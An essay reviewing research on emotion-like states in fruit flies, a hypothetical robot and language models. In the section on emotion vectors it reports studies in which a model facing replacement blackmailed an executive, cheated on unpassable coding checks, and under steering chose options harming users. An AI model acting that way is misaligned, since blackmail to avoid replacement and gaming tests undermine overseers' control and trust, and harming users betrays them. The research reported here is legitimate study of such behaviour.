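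*Anti-instinctive Learning Behavior Revealed by Locomotion-Triggered Mild Heat Stress in Drosophila* describes a reversed version in which walking turned on the heat. Some of the yoked flies became much less active, but the drop did not correlate significantly with how long each had been heated. This is some evidence against a simple build-up of heat stress as the cause, but the flies may still have been accidentally punished for walking. Researchers could test this by comparing yoked flies that received many shocks while walking with those that received most of them at rest.

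Identical shocks may also affect the two groups differently. A master that is very sensitive to shock can end each one quickly, but an equally sensitive yoked fly is shocked until its partner responds. Some yoked flies will therefore receive much more shock than they would have if they had control, even though the totals for the two groups are equal.

Stress can make flies walk less even when they have had little chance to learn that escape is useless. Ostrowski, Salari and colleagues found in *A biphasic locomotor response to acute unsignaled high temperature exposure in Drosophila* that a single 30-second exposure to 37°C or 41°C reduced walking. Flies that could hardly move during the heat also walked less afterwards, so tiredness was not the cause. The reduction lasted at least five hours after several exposures to 41°C, and at least eight hours after a minute of brief shocks. Stronger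 shocks reduced walking more.

Heat or shock itself seems to make flies less active for hours, wherever researchers test them. Lack of control seems to have an additional effect that is shorter-lived and harder to reproduce. Yang's yoked flies were more active than the masters when they returned to the chambers after two hours. Yang also tried six lengths of training, from five to 30 minutes, and only ten minutes made yoked flies significantly less active than masters. However, most of these groups had only 16 flies, so Yang may have missed effects of the shorter and longer sessions.

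### How far the helplessness spreads

Some behaviours other than ordinary walking changed too. Batsching and colleagues shocked flies whenever they entered one half of the chamber. The masters learned to avoid that half within a minute, but the yoked flies showed no avoidance in the first round of training and testing and caught up only in the second. Yoked flies also took twice as long as masters to leave the chamber for a brightly lit vial.

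The effect disappeared outside the shock chamber. Yoked males courted females as readily as masters did. In an open field the two groups behaved alike, although both walked less and kept less to the edge than unshocked flies. By contrast, the other Würzburg team later found that wall-following increased after foot shocks. Moving the flies to a heat chamber of similar size also removed the difference between yoked and master flies, but taking them out and putting them back into a shock chamber did not.

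A fly would behave this way if it had learned that its actions have no effect in that chamber, or if it had learned not to walk in that kind of chamber. An emotion state should persist when the fly moves to a new place, at least for a few minutes. Yang describes a 1996 experiment that found such a transfer. Brown and colleagues shook flies in a Y-shaped maze, and those that had been unable to escape the shaking were slower to escape in a different apparatus 12 hours later.

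Helplessness does not necessarily require a brain. Chittka and colleagues point out that it can develop in rats with severed spinal cords and in headless cockroaches. They add that antidepressants would be unlikely to help these animals but do help some intact insects. In Yang's experiments, a drug that reduces serotonin removed the difference between yoked and master females, but not the difference between yoked and master males. Because the flies ate the drug, it could have acted anywhere in the nervous system.

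Baciadonna and colleagues warn against treating fly helplessness as a central emotional state, because it could be an adjustment to one context. They prefer the term "learned thanatosis", after the way some animals play dead when caught. This term doesn't imply despair, but it is not very accurate, because yoked flies walk less but don't stop.

### Days of vibration

A state that lasts for days and affects behaviour in several places would be better evidence. Ries, Hermanns and colleagues (2017), in *Serotonin modulates a depression-like state in Drosophila responsive to lithium treatment*, put groups of male flies in narrow tubes and vibrated the tubes 300 times a second. The vibration came in 20-second bursts with ten-second pauses, and after every 15 minutes the flies rested for half an hour. This went on for eight to ten hours a day. Control flies were kept in the same kind of tube, also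 without food or water, but without vibration.

The main test was a walkway with a 4.5-millimetre gap, slightly too wide for a fly to cross. A fly that tries anyway visibly reaches its front legs over its head. Over three days of vibration, attempts to cross fell from 50% to 30% of approaches. The researchers also compared stressed and control flies in other tests.

| Test | Stressed flies compared with controls |
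|---|---|
| Free walking for 15 minutes | Walked less |
| Meeting a female | Took longer to start courting |
| Crossing a strip of sweet glycerol while hungry | Stopped to eat less often |
| Running towards light after a jolt | No difference |
| Turning to follow a rotating pattern | No difference |

The last two results show that the flies could still run and see. They do not fully exclude fatigue, because a fly might manage a six-second sprint but not 15 minutes of walking. Lower arousal could also explain why the flies did less on their own but reacted normally to strong stimuli.

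Neither explanation fits the glycerol result as easily. A tired or sluggish fly should stop more often, but these flies walked over the food. They may have found it less attractive, which would resemble anhedonia, the loss of interest in pleasures typical of human depression. They may also have been worse at tasting it. Measuring the weakest sugar solution that makes stressed and control flies extend their mouthparts would help distinguish these possibilities.

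Learned inactivity is a less likely explanation here than in the yoked experiments, because *rutabaga* and *dunce* mutants, which learn poorly, still made fewer attempts to climb after four days of vibration. Males rejected by unreceptive females for four days climbed as much as before, so not every bad experience produces this response.

Ries and colleagues call the vibration uncontrollable, but they had no comparison group that could switch it off, so its effects may not depend on lack of control. The testers could also soon tell which flies had been vibrated from how they climbed. They did not know this in the other tests, so those results are a useful check on the climbing results.

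### Serotonin, lithium and sugar

The mushroom bodies are paired structures in the insect brain that are important for memory. After vibration, the serotonin signal in their α-lobes, measured relative to another brain region, was 21% lower than in controls. It did not change significantly in the β- or γ-lobes. Ries and colleagues propose that serotonin promotes activity in the α-lobes and inhibits it in the γ-lobes. If so, vibration would make flies less active by reducing serotonin in the α-lobes.

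To test this, the researchers kept a group of serotonin neurons active, which prevented the decline in climbing. Reducing a serotonin receptor called 5-HT-1B in the γ-lobe cells also prevented it, as the model predicts if these cells restrain the fly. However, silencing the α- and β-lobe cells did not make unstressed flies climb less, so a lack of α-lobe output alone does not seem to be enough to reduce climbing. This comparison is imperfect because the researchers kept only flies that had tried to climb on at least four of ten approaches beforehand, which could hide a low starting rate.

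Several substances restored climbing when stressed flies consumed them overnight:

- Lithium chloride at a low dose returned climbing to its original level without affecting control flies. Ten times as much made both groups climb excessively.
- Fluoxetine, the antidepressant sold as Prozac, helped less than lithium.
- 5-HTP, which the body turns into serotonin, also worked.
- Plain sugar solution worked about as well as 5-HTP, unless the researchers added a drug that blocks the production of serotonin.

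Arabinose, which tastes sweet to flies but does not nourish them, had a similar effect, so the sugar did not work by supplying energy. Hunger does not explain the result either, because hungry flies normally try to climb more than fed ones. According to Baciadonna and colleagues, later work traced the effect of sugar through octopamine neurons to the PAM dopamine neurons, and from there to serotonin neurons in the mushroom bodies. The PAM neurons are the reward neurons that also reduce wall-following, so two different measures of a "bad state" depend partly on the same cells.

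Recovery with antidepressants makes the comparison with depression more interesting but does not establish it, because serotonin affects many behaviours and a drug can raise activity without changing mood. A larger gap is that Ries and colleagues tested the drugs and the genetic changes only on climbing. If one central state reduces climbing, walking, courtship and interest in sugar, restoring serotonin in the right cells should restore all four together, which these results do not yet show.

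Baciadonna and colleagues nevertheless treat the vibration experiments as a good example of combining behaviour with neurobiology to infer an emotion-like state. That seems fair for a lasting loss of motivation, which experiments with other kinds of stress now also support. In *miR-34 regulates stress-induced depression-like state through the WDR26 ortholog melancholy in Drosophila*, flies of both sexes underwent a varied series of stressors. The flies lost some of their preference for sugar and showed "behavioural despair" in a swimming test, and their brains contained less miR-34, a small RNA molecule that regulates other genes.

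### An odour between good and bad

A judgement bias test measures how an animal interprets an ambiguous signal. *Physically stressed bees expect less reward* explains that people with anxiety or depression tend to read ambiguous information negatively. Researchers therefore teach animals that one signal predicts something good and another something bad, expose some of them to an unpleasant experience, and then present a signal in between. If the stressed animals treat it more like the bad signal than the unstressed animals do, their state has altered a judgement not directly related to the stress. *Agitated Honeybees Exhibit Pessimistic Cognitive Biases* reported this result in honeybees that had been shaken.

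In *State-dependent judgement bias in Drosophila* (2018), Deakin, Mendl and colleagues trained groups of flies for one minute with an odour and electric shocks, and for another minute with a second odour and sugar. They then shook half of the groups for a minute on a laboratory mixer. The flies then had two minutes to choose between a tube of plain air and a tube containing the sugar odour, the shock odour or an equal blend of the two. A fly had to walk into a tube to make either choice, so lower activity alone could not be mistaken for pessimism.

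| Odour offered | Effect of shaking on the share of flies that chose it | *p* |
|---|---|---|
| Sugar odour | 15.7 percentage points lower | 0.060 |
| Equal blend | 18.9 points lower | 0.025 |
| Shock odour | 9.8 points higher | 0.228 |

The *p* value is the probability of a difference at least this large if shaking had no effect. Only the result for the blend is below the usual threshold of 0.05, and it comes from about ten groups of flies, five shaken and five not.

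The direction of the last result follows from the paper's statistics. Deakin and colleagues report an *F* value of 3.93 for whether the effect of shaking differed between the three odours. The three differences give that value only if shaking made flies choose the shock odour more often. If all three differences had been in the same direction, *F* would have been about 0.3.

A pessimistic fly should avoid the shock odour at least as much as before. Shaken flies instead seemed less attracted to the good odour and less repelled by the bad one, as would be expected if they remembered the training less well, smelled the odours less clearly or chose more carelessly. The weaker avoidance of the shock odour could be due to chance, but it isn't evidence of pessimism.

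The blend was also a poor halfway point. Averaged over shaken and unshaken flies, it attracted almost exactly as many flies as the sugar odour, and about 35 percentage points more than the shock odour. Deakin and colleagues think it probably smelled more like the sugar odour. If so, the results for the blend and the sugar odour may both show a weaker response to a smell that predicts sugar. The researchers themselves suggest that the flies may have valued the reward less.

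They argue that the shaking did not cause memory loss, because shaken flies still chose the sugar odour more often than untrained flies did, and because the shaking was gentler than the kind that causes brain injury in flies. The flies' choices show only that some memory survived. *Modelling Neural Disorders* describes how repeated mechanical stress impairs odour learning in flies through excess dopamine, without visible damage to the brain. One minute of shaking is much milder, but it came just after the flies had learned the odours, when a new memory may be easy to disturb.

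One odour always accompanied sugar and the other shock, so shaking might have changed how flies respond to one of the odours, regardless of what they had learned about it. Swapping the odours in half of the groups or shaking untrained flies would test this.

Learning might explain even a clean result. *Judgement bias may be explained by shifts in stimulus response curves* proposes that an experience can change how widely an animal extends what it has learned to similar signals, without making it expect better or worse outcomes. In that study, bees given a surprise drop of sugar responded more to in-between signals but less to completely new ones, which general optimism would not predict. Chittka and colleagues cite other recent work in which an emotion-like bias remained the best explanation after the researchers considered motivation and attention. The dispute is mostly about bees, because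 a single blend cannot show the shape of a fly's response curve.

Baciadonna and colleagues count Deakin's experiment as the only judgement bias test in flies so far. They note the problem with the blend and add that flies tested in groups may influence one another. They also describe a better version of the test in bumblebees. Bees were tested one at a time with three in-between colours, and chose between a chamber that had offered a high reward and one that had offered a low reward. Bees that had been shaken or briefly trapped chose the high-reward chamber less often.

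A similar test for single flies, with several blends, would show whether shaking shifts their choices towards the bad outcome or only makes them less consistent. Researchers could then vibrate flies for days, give some of them lithium or sugar overnight, and run the same test. If the treatment that restored climbing also removed a pessimistic bias, the loss of climbing and the bias would probably have a common cause.

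## Artificial agents that have the same four properties

An engineer could build a machine that stays agitated after a threat, becomes oversensitive after damage and makes pessimistic choices. Anderson and Adolphs discussed this possibility in their 2014 paper. On one view, insects are just complicated robots, with reflexes connected by feedback loops. If so, it should be possible in principle to build a robot that has emotions.

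Anderson and Adolphs replied that an engineer can program a robot to act afraid, much as an actor does, without giving it a central emotion state. By their definition, such a robot has no emotions. If flies have central emotion states, they are not "robots" in this sense. But Anderson and Adolphs also thought that once scientists understand how nervous systems encode these states, someone might build approximations of them in a computer.

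This reply distinguishes a fly from a puppet, but not from a machine with internal states of its own. Anderson and Adolphs identify an emotion state mainly by its triggers and effects, and a very simple machine can meet those conditions.

### Braitenberg's vehicles

Anderson and Adolphs cite the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg for the idea of insects as little robots. His book *Vehicles*, from the 1980s, describes a series of imaginary machines. One has two light sensors at the front and two motors, each driving a wheel. Each sensor speeds up the motor on its own side, so a lamp on the left makes the left wheel turn faster and the vehicle veers right, away from the light. Braitenberg called this vehicle a coward. If each sensor is connected to the opposite motor instead, the vehicle turns towards the lamp and accelerates into it, which looks like aggression.

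The coward's response is scalable, because a brighter lamp makes it flee faster, and it has negative valence in the behavioural sense. But the response ends when the lamp goes out, and it affects only steering and speed. The vehicle needs to store something to gain persistence and generalization.

### A robot with one stored number

One number is enough. Imagine a small wheeled robot with a battery, a charging point and a stored number *A*, for alarm, which works like the leaky integrator in the shadow experiment. The robot follows four rules:

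1. Each collision harder than 2 newtons adds 1 to *A*.
2. *A* halves every ten seconds.
3. While *A* is above 0.5, the robot drives away from whatever it last hit, at 5 × *A* centimetres per second.
4. Otherwise, it goes to the charging point if its battery is at or below (50 − 20*A*)%.

Suppose the battery is at 45%, so an undisturbed robot would go and charge. The table shows what the robot does after one or more collisions in quick succession.

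| Collisions | Initial speed of retreat | Retreat lasts | Robot starts to charge after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 cm per second | 10 seconds | 20 seconds |
| 2 | 10 cm per second | 20 seconds | 30 seconds |
| 4 | 20 cm per second | 30 seconds | 40 seconds |

The robot's response outlasts the collision, so it is persistent. It is scalable because more collisions cause a faster and longer retreat. It has negative valence because the robot moves away from what it hit. It generalizes because a collision also delays recharging. For the last ten seconds before charging, the robot has stopped retreating but still does not respond to the charging point, so its retreat cannot explain the whole delay. Similarly, the hungry flies stopped running well before they went back to the food.

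The robot also passes the body-clock test, which checks whether changing a central state changes all its effects together. If an engineer makes *A* halve every 20 seconds instead of every 10, the retreat and the delay in charging both last twice as long. Passing the test shows that several behaviours share a cause, but that cause can be very simple.

One more rule would make the robot pessimistic. Suppose it uses its camera to score each opening ahead from 0 for a clear doorway to 1 for a solid wall, and turns back if the score is above 0.5 − 0.1*A. A calm robot would drive through an opening that scores 0.4. Just after two collisions, the limit would be 0.3, so the robot would turn back from the same opening.

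### Damage that lowers the threshold

Suppose that a collision harder than 20 newtons permanently lowers the threshold in the first rule from 2 newtons to 1. Brushing against a curtain with a force of 1.5 newtons used to have no effect, but it now makes the robot retreat. This is the machine counterpart of allodynia. The robot does not develop hyperalgesia, because a 5-newton collision still adds 1 to *A*. Injured flies also showed allodynia without hyperalgesia. To copy the flies' timing, the engineer could make the threshold fall between the third and seventh days after the damage.

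The threshold and the alarm are separate, so in an empty room *A* stays at zero and the damaged robot behaves normally. If it brushed against something soft every five seconds, *A* would settle into a cycle between about 2.4 and 3.4, and the robot would keep retreating and never stop to charge. An undamaged robot would not respond to the same touches.

An observer might call this robot chronically anxious, although the only lasting change is in its threshold. Injured flies could seem anxious for the same reason if their surroundings kept triggering their more sensitive nociceptors. To learn whether an injury causes a lasting emotion-like state, researchers should therefore test the flies somewhere without heat, jolts or other flies bumping into them.

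### What the fly has and the robot lacks

The most obvious difference is that flies learn which odour predicts a shock, whereas the robot can hit the same table leg every day without learning to avoid it. Flies also have many internal states that affect one another, such as hunger, courtship and aggression, but the robot's alarm competes only with its need to charge.

A fly's states are also physically more complicated than the robot's. They depend on loops of neurons, slow-acting chemicals and even the death of cells, and they last from seconds to weeks. Finally, a fly must eat, avoid injury and keep its body working to stay alive. The robot has a battery, but if it runs flat, an engineer can undo any harm by recharging it.

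An engineer could add much of this to the robot, starting with a memory for places and several competing needs. But the four-property test requires none of it. Anyone who thinks a fly has an emotion state and this robot lacks one needs a further reason, such as the flexibility of the fly's behaviour or the biology behind it.

### Simulating a fly brain

Researchers can simulate the fly's own wiring instead of inventing a mechanism. In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues published a simulation of more than 125,000 neurons in the fly brain, based on a map of their connections and predictions of which neurons excite others and which inhibit them. When they switched on the simulated cells that taste sugar, activity spread to neurons that make a fly extend its mouthparts to feed.

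Each neuron in this simulation is itself a leaky integrator with a time constant of only about 20 milliseconds. Without further input, less than a thousandth of its stored signal remains after 140 milliseconds. A state that lasts for minutes would have to come from neurons that keep exciting one another.

The feedback formula for the pCd neurons, *τ* = *τ*₀ / (1 − *w*), shows how difficult this would be. To turn a time constant of 20 milliseconds into the 83 seconds measured in those neurons, the feedback would have to replace about 99.976% of the activity that leaks away. At 99.876%, the time constant would be 16 seconds. A real brain is unlikely to keep such a precise balance, so the slow effects of neuropeptides and similar chemicals probably account for much of the persistence. The simulation leaves these out, so it might reproduce a fly's reflexes well and still have no state like the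 one that keeps males aggressive for ten minutes.

Simulations may be more useful for studying injury. The newer maps include the ventral nerve cord, so researchers could delete 40% of the simulated GABA neurons that serve the middle legs and test whether weaker nociceptor signals can then reach the escape muscles. If they can, that would support central disinhibition as the cause of the hypersensitivity.

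### Mood as a running average of surprises

The robot's alarm is useful only if one collision makes another more likely. In 2016, Eran Eldar and colleagues proposed a similar function for human mood, using reinforcement learning, a branch of computer science in which an agent learns from rewards. Such an agent predicts each reward and then calculates its surprise, *δ*, which is the actual reward minus the predicted one. In their theory, mood is a running average of recent surprises. A simple version is:

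*m*(new) = *m*(old) + *η*(*δ* − *m*(old))

Here *m* is mood, and *η* (eta) is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how quickly old surprises fade. Mood then affects how good the next reward seems.

Suppose an agent expects five fruits from every tree, but it is spring and every tree has eight. Each tree gives it a surprise of +3. With *η* at 0.2, its mood rises from zero to about 2.6 after nine trees. At the tenth tree, an agent that has no mood and corrects its prediction by a tenth of the surprise would raise the prediction from 5 to 5.3. If mood adds 2.6 to how good the reward seems, the prediction rises to about 5.6 instead, so the agent learns almost twice as fast. This helps when rewards in different places tend to rise or fall together.

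Mood in this sense has all four properties. It fades gradually, grows with the size and number of surprises, can be positive or negative, and carries over from one tree to the next. But if mood affects the agent too strongly, the agent comes to expect more than it will get, and the disappointments then lower its mood again.

Daniel Bennett and colleagues proposed a newer version in 2022, in which mood is a running total, fading over time, of how much better or worse the agent's actions are than what it would usually do. Both are theories of human mood, but engineers can program either into an artificial agent in a few lines of code.

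Related quantities can also develop in large language models, the systems behind chatbots, without anyone programming them in. *The Value Axis* (2026) reports that the model Qwen3-8B has an internal signal that tracks how likely its current approach to a problem is to succeed. Changing this signal alters how confident the model is and how often it abandons a line of reasoning to try another.

*Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026) describes a similar experiment by Han and colleagues. They rewarded a small language model for reaching one kind of tile in a maze and penalised it for reaching another. The internal signal that separated success from failure also responded to right and wrong answers in maths. Amplifying the failure side of this signal made the model express self-doubt and refuse more requests. But Williams points out that a calm chess player can track who is winning without feeling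 much pleasure or displeasure.

### How researchers find emotions in a language model

A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A concept often corresponds to a particular pattern in these numbers, called a vector. Researchers can measure how strongly a vector is present, or add it to the activations while the model runs. Adding a vector is called steering and has a similar purpose to switching on a fly's neurons with light.

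In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, such as "happy" and "desperate". The stories had to convey the emotion without naming it. They then averaged the model's activations for each emotion, subtracted the average across all emotions, and removed patterns that also occur in neutral text.

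The resulting vectors differed mainly in valence. Their positions along this dimension correlated at 0.81 with people's ratings of how pleasant the emotions are. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) found correlations of up to 0.76 and 0.83 in two smaller models. Sofroniew and colleagues did not find this structure very surprising, because a much simpler analysis of emotion words might produce it too.

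The vectors also responded to the meaning of a situation. When a user wrote that they felt great after taking a painkiller, the "terrified" vector was more active for a dose of 8,000 milligrams than for 1,000, although the rest of the message was identical. This is a kind of scalability, but it might only show that the model correctly judged the danger to the user.

### Changing the vectors changes behaviour

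Steering provides better evidence that the vectors affect behavior. Sofroniew and colleagues tested an early version of the model in a fictional company, where it learned that it was about to be replaced and that the executive responsible was having an affair. Without steering, it blackmailed him in 22% of trials. Adding a small amount of the "desperate" vector raised this to 72%, and adding the same amount of the "calm" vector reduced it to zero.

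In another test, the model had to write code for a task where no honest solution could pass all the checks. It cheated about 5% of the time when steered strongly away from the "desperate" vector and about 70% of the time when steered strongly towards it. The text did not always sound desperate, so the vector can change what the model does without changing its tone.

A vector derived from short stories can therefore affect decisions about blackmail and code, which is strong evidence that it generalizes. However, both "happy" and "sad" reduced blackmail, so the effect doesn't depend only on whether the state is good or bad.

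Other researchers have found similar effects. *Emotions Where Art Thou* (2025) had already reported that steering could shift emotion in several languages, including Hindi, where the results were weakest. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) found that steering changed behaviour in models with as few as 124 million parameters, the numbers a model learns during training. In these small models, though, the vectors for opposites such as "happy" and "sad" did not point in opposite directions.

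### Whether the state lasts

Persistence is the hardest of the four properties to find in a language model. A person who has just received terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence, but Sofroniew and colleagues found that Claude's emotion vectors mostly follow the emotion relevant to the next few words. These vectors also represent the emotions of the user and of fictional characters in much the same way as Claude's own.

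The team then trained a detector to find a character's underlying emotion even when the character was hiding it or talking about something else. Depending on the type of dialogue, it picked the correct emotion out of 15 in 39–83% of cases, compared with 7% by chance. But when the researchers ran it on ordinary documents, the passages it responded to most had little emotional content. They concluded that it had probably learned quirks of the training dialogues.

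The emotion researchers Goldenberg and Gross (2026) consider the lack of persistence a serious objection. In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, they argue that fear narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares a person to act, and that these changes last for a whole episode. They argue that Claude's vectors only alter its output, as any other part of the context would, and that the structure of the model's computation is fixed.

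A fixed structure does not rule out a lasting state, though. The robot's program never changes either, but its stored number affects all its later responses. In a language model, the text so far could have the same effect, because the model uses it to produce each new token. So could the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results from earlier tokens for the model to look up. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that the model may recall an emotion from earlier in the conversation when it becomes relevant, so persistence may be the wrong thing to expect from this kind of system.

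*One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) reports that steering a model only at the start of its answer, sometimes for a single token, often has much of the effect of steering it throughout. The effect might last because a hidden state persists, or because the first words influence the rest.

Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, distinguished between these explanations. They told a model that it was in one of two places with meaningless names, such as Zone K7 and Zone M2, and asked it to describe its experience there. The model visited each zone six times. They made a vector from the difference between passages about pleasant and unpleasant states, and used it to steer the model in only one zone. They then turned the steering off and asked the model which zone it wanted to continue in.

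Positive steering made the model more likely to choose that zone, and negative steering made it less likely. Part of the effect came from the text, because the model had written more cheerful descriptions under positive steering. In a second version, Berg and Kaiser used descriptions written without steering, and steered the model only while it read the ones about one zone. The words were identical in every condition, so only the cache differed. The model's preference still shifted, and stronger steering shifted it more. The effect was clear in five of the seven models they tested.

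A hidden trace can therefore outlast the steering, grow with the steering's strength and cause something like approach or avoidance. But it looks more like a memory of a place than a mood. When the passages described visits by a person called Maya, the model's own choice shifted about as much. The model also predicted that someone who had never visited either zone would have the same preference. The flies that kept avoiding places where their nociceptors had been active may also have been remembering a place rather than experiencing a mood.

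The trace may also fade differently from the robot's alarm, which decays with time, because a conversation stays available to the model unless someone removes it. *Relational Positioning as a Measurable Risk Object* (2026) found that a model's stance towards a user, which is not an emotion, built up over about six turns and then held steady. The stance returned to normal when the researchers cut those turns from the history.

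### Pain vectors and attempts to escape

*The Pain Axis* (2026) looks for a counterpart of pain in AI models and identifies a vector that responds when someone directs harm at the model but not when the user is suffering. Steering larger models with this vector made them choose options that harm the user, which they almost never did otherwise. The paper interprets this as a breakdown in harm avoidance rather than an attempt to escape a pain-like state.

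"Pain" may also be the wrong name for such a vector. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), researchers asked a model to complete the phrase "I feel:" while steering it with a pain vector. At the highest dose, all ten completions contained words such as "guilty" or "worthless". The experiment also tested other vectors and doses, and none of its 160 completions mentioned physical pain.

A better test is whether a model will act to end a negative state. Berg and Kaiser gave one model, OLMo-2-32B, a tool that cancelled the steering in its next response, without telling it what the steering did. The model used the tool on about 35% of turns under strong negative steering and 21% under weaker negative steering. The rate was 4–5% under positive steering and about 7% under steering with random vectors. The model did not seek positive steering significantly more often than when it had received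 no steering.

This resembles an animal taking a painkiller. But the model was also writing about how things were going, so it may have reacted to its own gloomy text. Williams proposes avoiding this problem by having the model choose between buttons without writing anything in between.

Williams also suggests a judgement bias test, which none of the three main studies in his review had tried. Researchers would first find ambiguous situations that a model interprets as good or bad about equally often, then check whether negative steering makes it more pessimistic. A positive result would be hard to interpret, because the model was trained on many descriptions of how people in a bad mood think and might be imitating them. A clear result in flies would not have this problem, because flies have no such descriptions to imitate.

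### What the researchers say about feeling

None of these teams claims to have shown that a language model feels anything. Sofroniew and colleagues use "functional emotions" to mean behaviour that resembles a person's under the influence of an emotion, and say that it does not imply subjective experience. In her Transmitter essay *What can AI teach us about ‘emotions’?*, Nicole Rust compares this use of "emotion" with saying that a laptop has "memory", since a laptop stores and retrieves information without the experience of remembering.

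Others doubt that even the term "functional emotion" is justified. Williams concludes that the evidence does not yet establish states that do the job of pleasant and unpleasant feelings, because it could also reflect preferences, beliefs or role-play. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) accepts that the models have a limited form of functional emotion, but denies that they have an emotional character.

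Berg and Kaiser leave open whether the model has experiences, and they do not rely on what it said about itself. In one conversation, OLMo wrote that it had no personal experiences and used the tool to remove the negative steering in the same turn.

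## Whether the four properties are evidence of feeling

A robot with one stored number can have all four properties, but few people would think it feels alarmed. Flies show the same properties, at least in part, and researchers disagree about whether this makes it any more likely that a fly feels something. Much of the disagreement is about probability, so this section first explains what makes an observation evidence.

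### How a property can be evidence

A property is evidence of feeling only if it is more likely in a system that feels than in one that does not. A wet pavement is normally evidence of rain, because pavements are wet more often after rain. But if a street-cleaning lorry sprays the pavement every morning, it will be wet whether or not it rained, so its wetness is little evidence of rain.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, makes this exact:

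odds of feeling after the observation = odds before × *p*₁ / *p*₀

Here *p*₁ is the probability of the property in a system that feels, and *p*₀ is its probability in one that does not.

The following figures are illustrative, because nobody knows the real ones. Suppose that 200 out of 1,000 systems feel, so each has a 20% chance of feeling. A property found in 95% of the feeling systems and 70% of the unfeeling ones would appear in 190 and 560 of them, respectively. A system with that property would have a 190 in 750 chance of feeling, or about 25%. A property found in 60% of the feeling systems and 10% of the unfeeling ones would appear in 120 and 80, which would raise the chance to 120 in 200, or 60%.

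| | Common property | Rarer property |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling systems that have it | 95% | 60% |
| Unfeeling systems that have it | 70% | 10% |
| Chance of feeling if a system has it | 25% | 60% |
| Chance of feeling if a system lacks it | 4% | 10% |

The rarer property is much better evidence of feeling because hardly any unfeeling system has it, although many feeling systems lack it too. The common property is more useful when it is missing, because a system without it has only a 4% chance of feeling.

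One stored quantity can produce all four properties, as it does in the robot, so someone who finds persistence in such a system should already expect the other three. Finding all four therefore raises the chance of feeling only from 20% to close to 25%. Four common properties would raise it to about 46% if they were independent.

### Setting feeling aside

Gibson told Caltech that assuming a fly shares a person's experience is problematic because the two have very different brains and evolutionary histories. Even if someone could prove that flies have emotions, he thinks they would probably not be the ones people have. Anderson and Adolphs leave open whether flies feel anything, because a fly cannot give a verbal report. In *Rediscovering Emotion in the Brain*, Adolphs and Anderson (2018) added that scientists lack good criteria for studying conscious experience in animals. Baciadonna and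 colleagues also set consciousness aside for now, but say they do not rule out basic forms of subjective experience in invertebrates.

Mendl, Neville and Paul (2022), in *Bridging the Gap*, think that indirect evidence of feeling is accumulating for a growing range of species. They describe reasoning that researchers often use but leave unstated. Scientists record how people's bodies and behaviour change when they report a feeling, and others look for the same changes in animals. This works only if the changes reliably accompany the feeling in people and the same link exists in the animal. The second assumption becomes less plausible with evolutionary distance from humans, so the method suits monkeys much better than flies.

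The four properties avoid part of this problem, because a fly can have them without looking or acting like a person. But for the same reason, they have no direct support from human reports. To use them as evidence of feeling, researchers would first have to show that people are more likely to feel a state that has the four properties than one that doesn't. That is not obvious, since Anderson and Adolphs cite evidence that people can have emotions they are not aware of.

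Researchers who study neurons can reasonably decline to estimate how likely it is that flies feel. The question is harder to avoid for someone who has to decide whether to anaesthetise flies before cutting off their legs, and who might prefer a rough estimate to none.

### One sign among several

Gibbons, Crump and colleagues (2022), in *Can insects feel pain?*, tried to provide something closer to an estimate. They assessed six orders of insects against eight criteria for sentience, the capacity to feel, that the philosopher Jonathan Birch and his colleagues had drawn up in 2021. An animal meets a criterion if it:

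- has nociceptors
- has brain regions that combine information from different senses
- has pathways that connect its nociceptors to those regions
- responds differently to harm when certain chemicals, such as painkillers, act on its nervous system
- weighs harm against rewards
- protects itself flexibly, for example by tending a wound
- learns what predicts harm
- seeks painkillers when it is injured

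The British government relied on the same framework when it included crabs, lobsters, octopuses and their relatives in the Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022.

Gibbons and colleagues found that adult flies, mosquitoes, cockroaches and termites met six of the criteria, which they call "strong evidence for pain". Adults of the other orders, except beetles, met three or four. The researchers found no good evidence that any insect failed a criterion, but for many combinations of insect and criterion there was too little research to judge. The two criteria that flies did not meet therefore remain open questions.

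None of the eight criteria tests for persistence or scalability. A fly could stay agitated for an hour after a shadow passes over it without meeting any of them. Generalization is closer to the criteria, because an animal that weighs harm against food must let one affect its response to the other.

Some criteria are much better evidence of feeling than others, and a total of six does not show which kind an animal has met. An animal without nociceptors could hardly feel a burn, but an unfeeling animal would also need nociceptors to avoid one. They resemble the common property in the table, which is more informative when it is missing. Seeking a painkiller only after an injury is probably more like the rarer property.

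Chittka and colleagues add evidence from attention, prediction, sleep and the ability to tell oneself from others. They trace the approach to the Swiss psychiatrist Auguste Forel, who looked for signs of mind in ants and bees in 1902. He and his contemporaries accepted that they could not prove that insects have minds, so they combined several kinds of evidence to judge how probable it was. Some of the modern examples come from flies: males that have been unable to mate seek out alcohol, flies exposed to dead flies die sooner, and some flies repeatedly ride a small carousel without any reward.

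Chittka and colleagues think these findings together make some form of experience in insects increasingly probable, though they don't claim that any of them is proof. This reasoning works if the findings are independent. Three independent signs, each twice as likely in an animal that feels as in one that doesn't, would raise a 20% chance of feeling to 67%. But the signs might have a common cause. For example, if the same dopamine neurons make both alcohol and sugar attractive, responses to the two are not separate evidence.

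Chittka and colleagues mention another possible explanation for why flies ride the carousel. Riding it may help a fly's brain learn to predict the sensations that come from its own movement. A fly could enjoy such practice, but it could also benefit from it without feeling anything.

### Adamo's robots

Shelley Adamo, a researcher at Dalhousie University in Canada, reached the opposite conclusion in *Is it pain if it does not hurt?* (2019). She argues that pain in insects is unlikely, partly because robots and computer characters can do the things that people take as signs of pain.

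One of Adamo's examples is a robot that had to feed and avoid an artificial predator. When it detected the predator, it accepted only high-quality food, though it normally took poorer food too. This resembles the pessimistic choices of shaken honeybees. A robotic rat with a programmed "discomfort" when wet learned to solve a water maze, as real rats do. Characters in the video game *Fallout 4* limp and guard their wounds after simulated damage. She concludes that complex, motivated behaviour does not require subjective experience.

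In terms of Bayes' rule, she argues that *p*₀ is high for both the four properties and some of the behaviour on Birch's list. If unfeeling systems can easily do all of this, then seeing an insect do it gives us little reason to think the insect feels.

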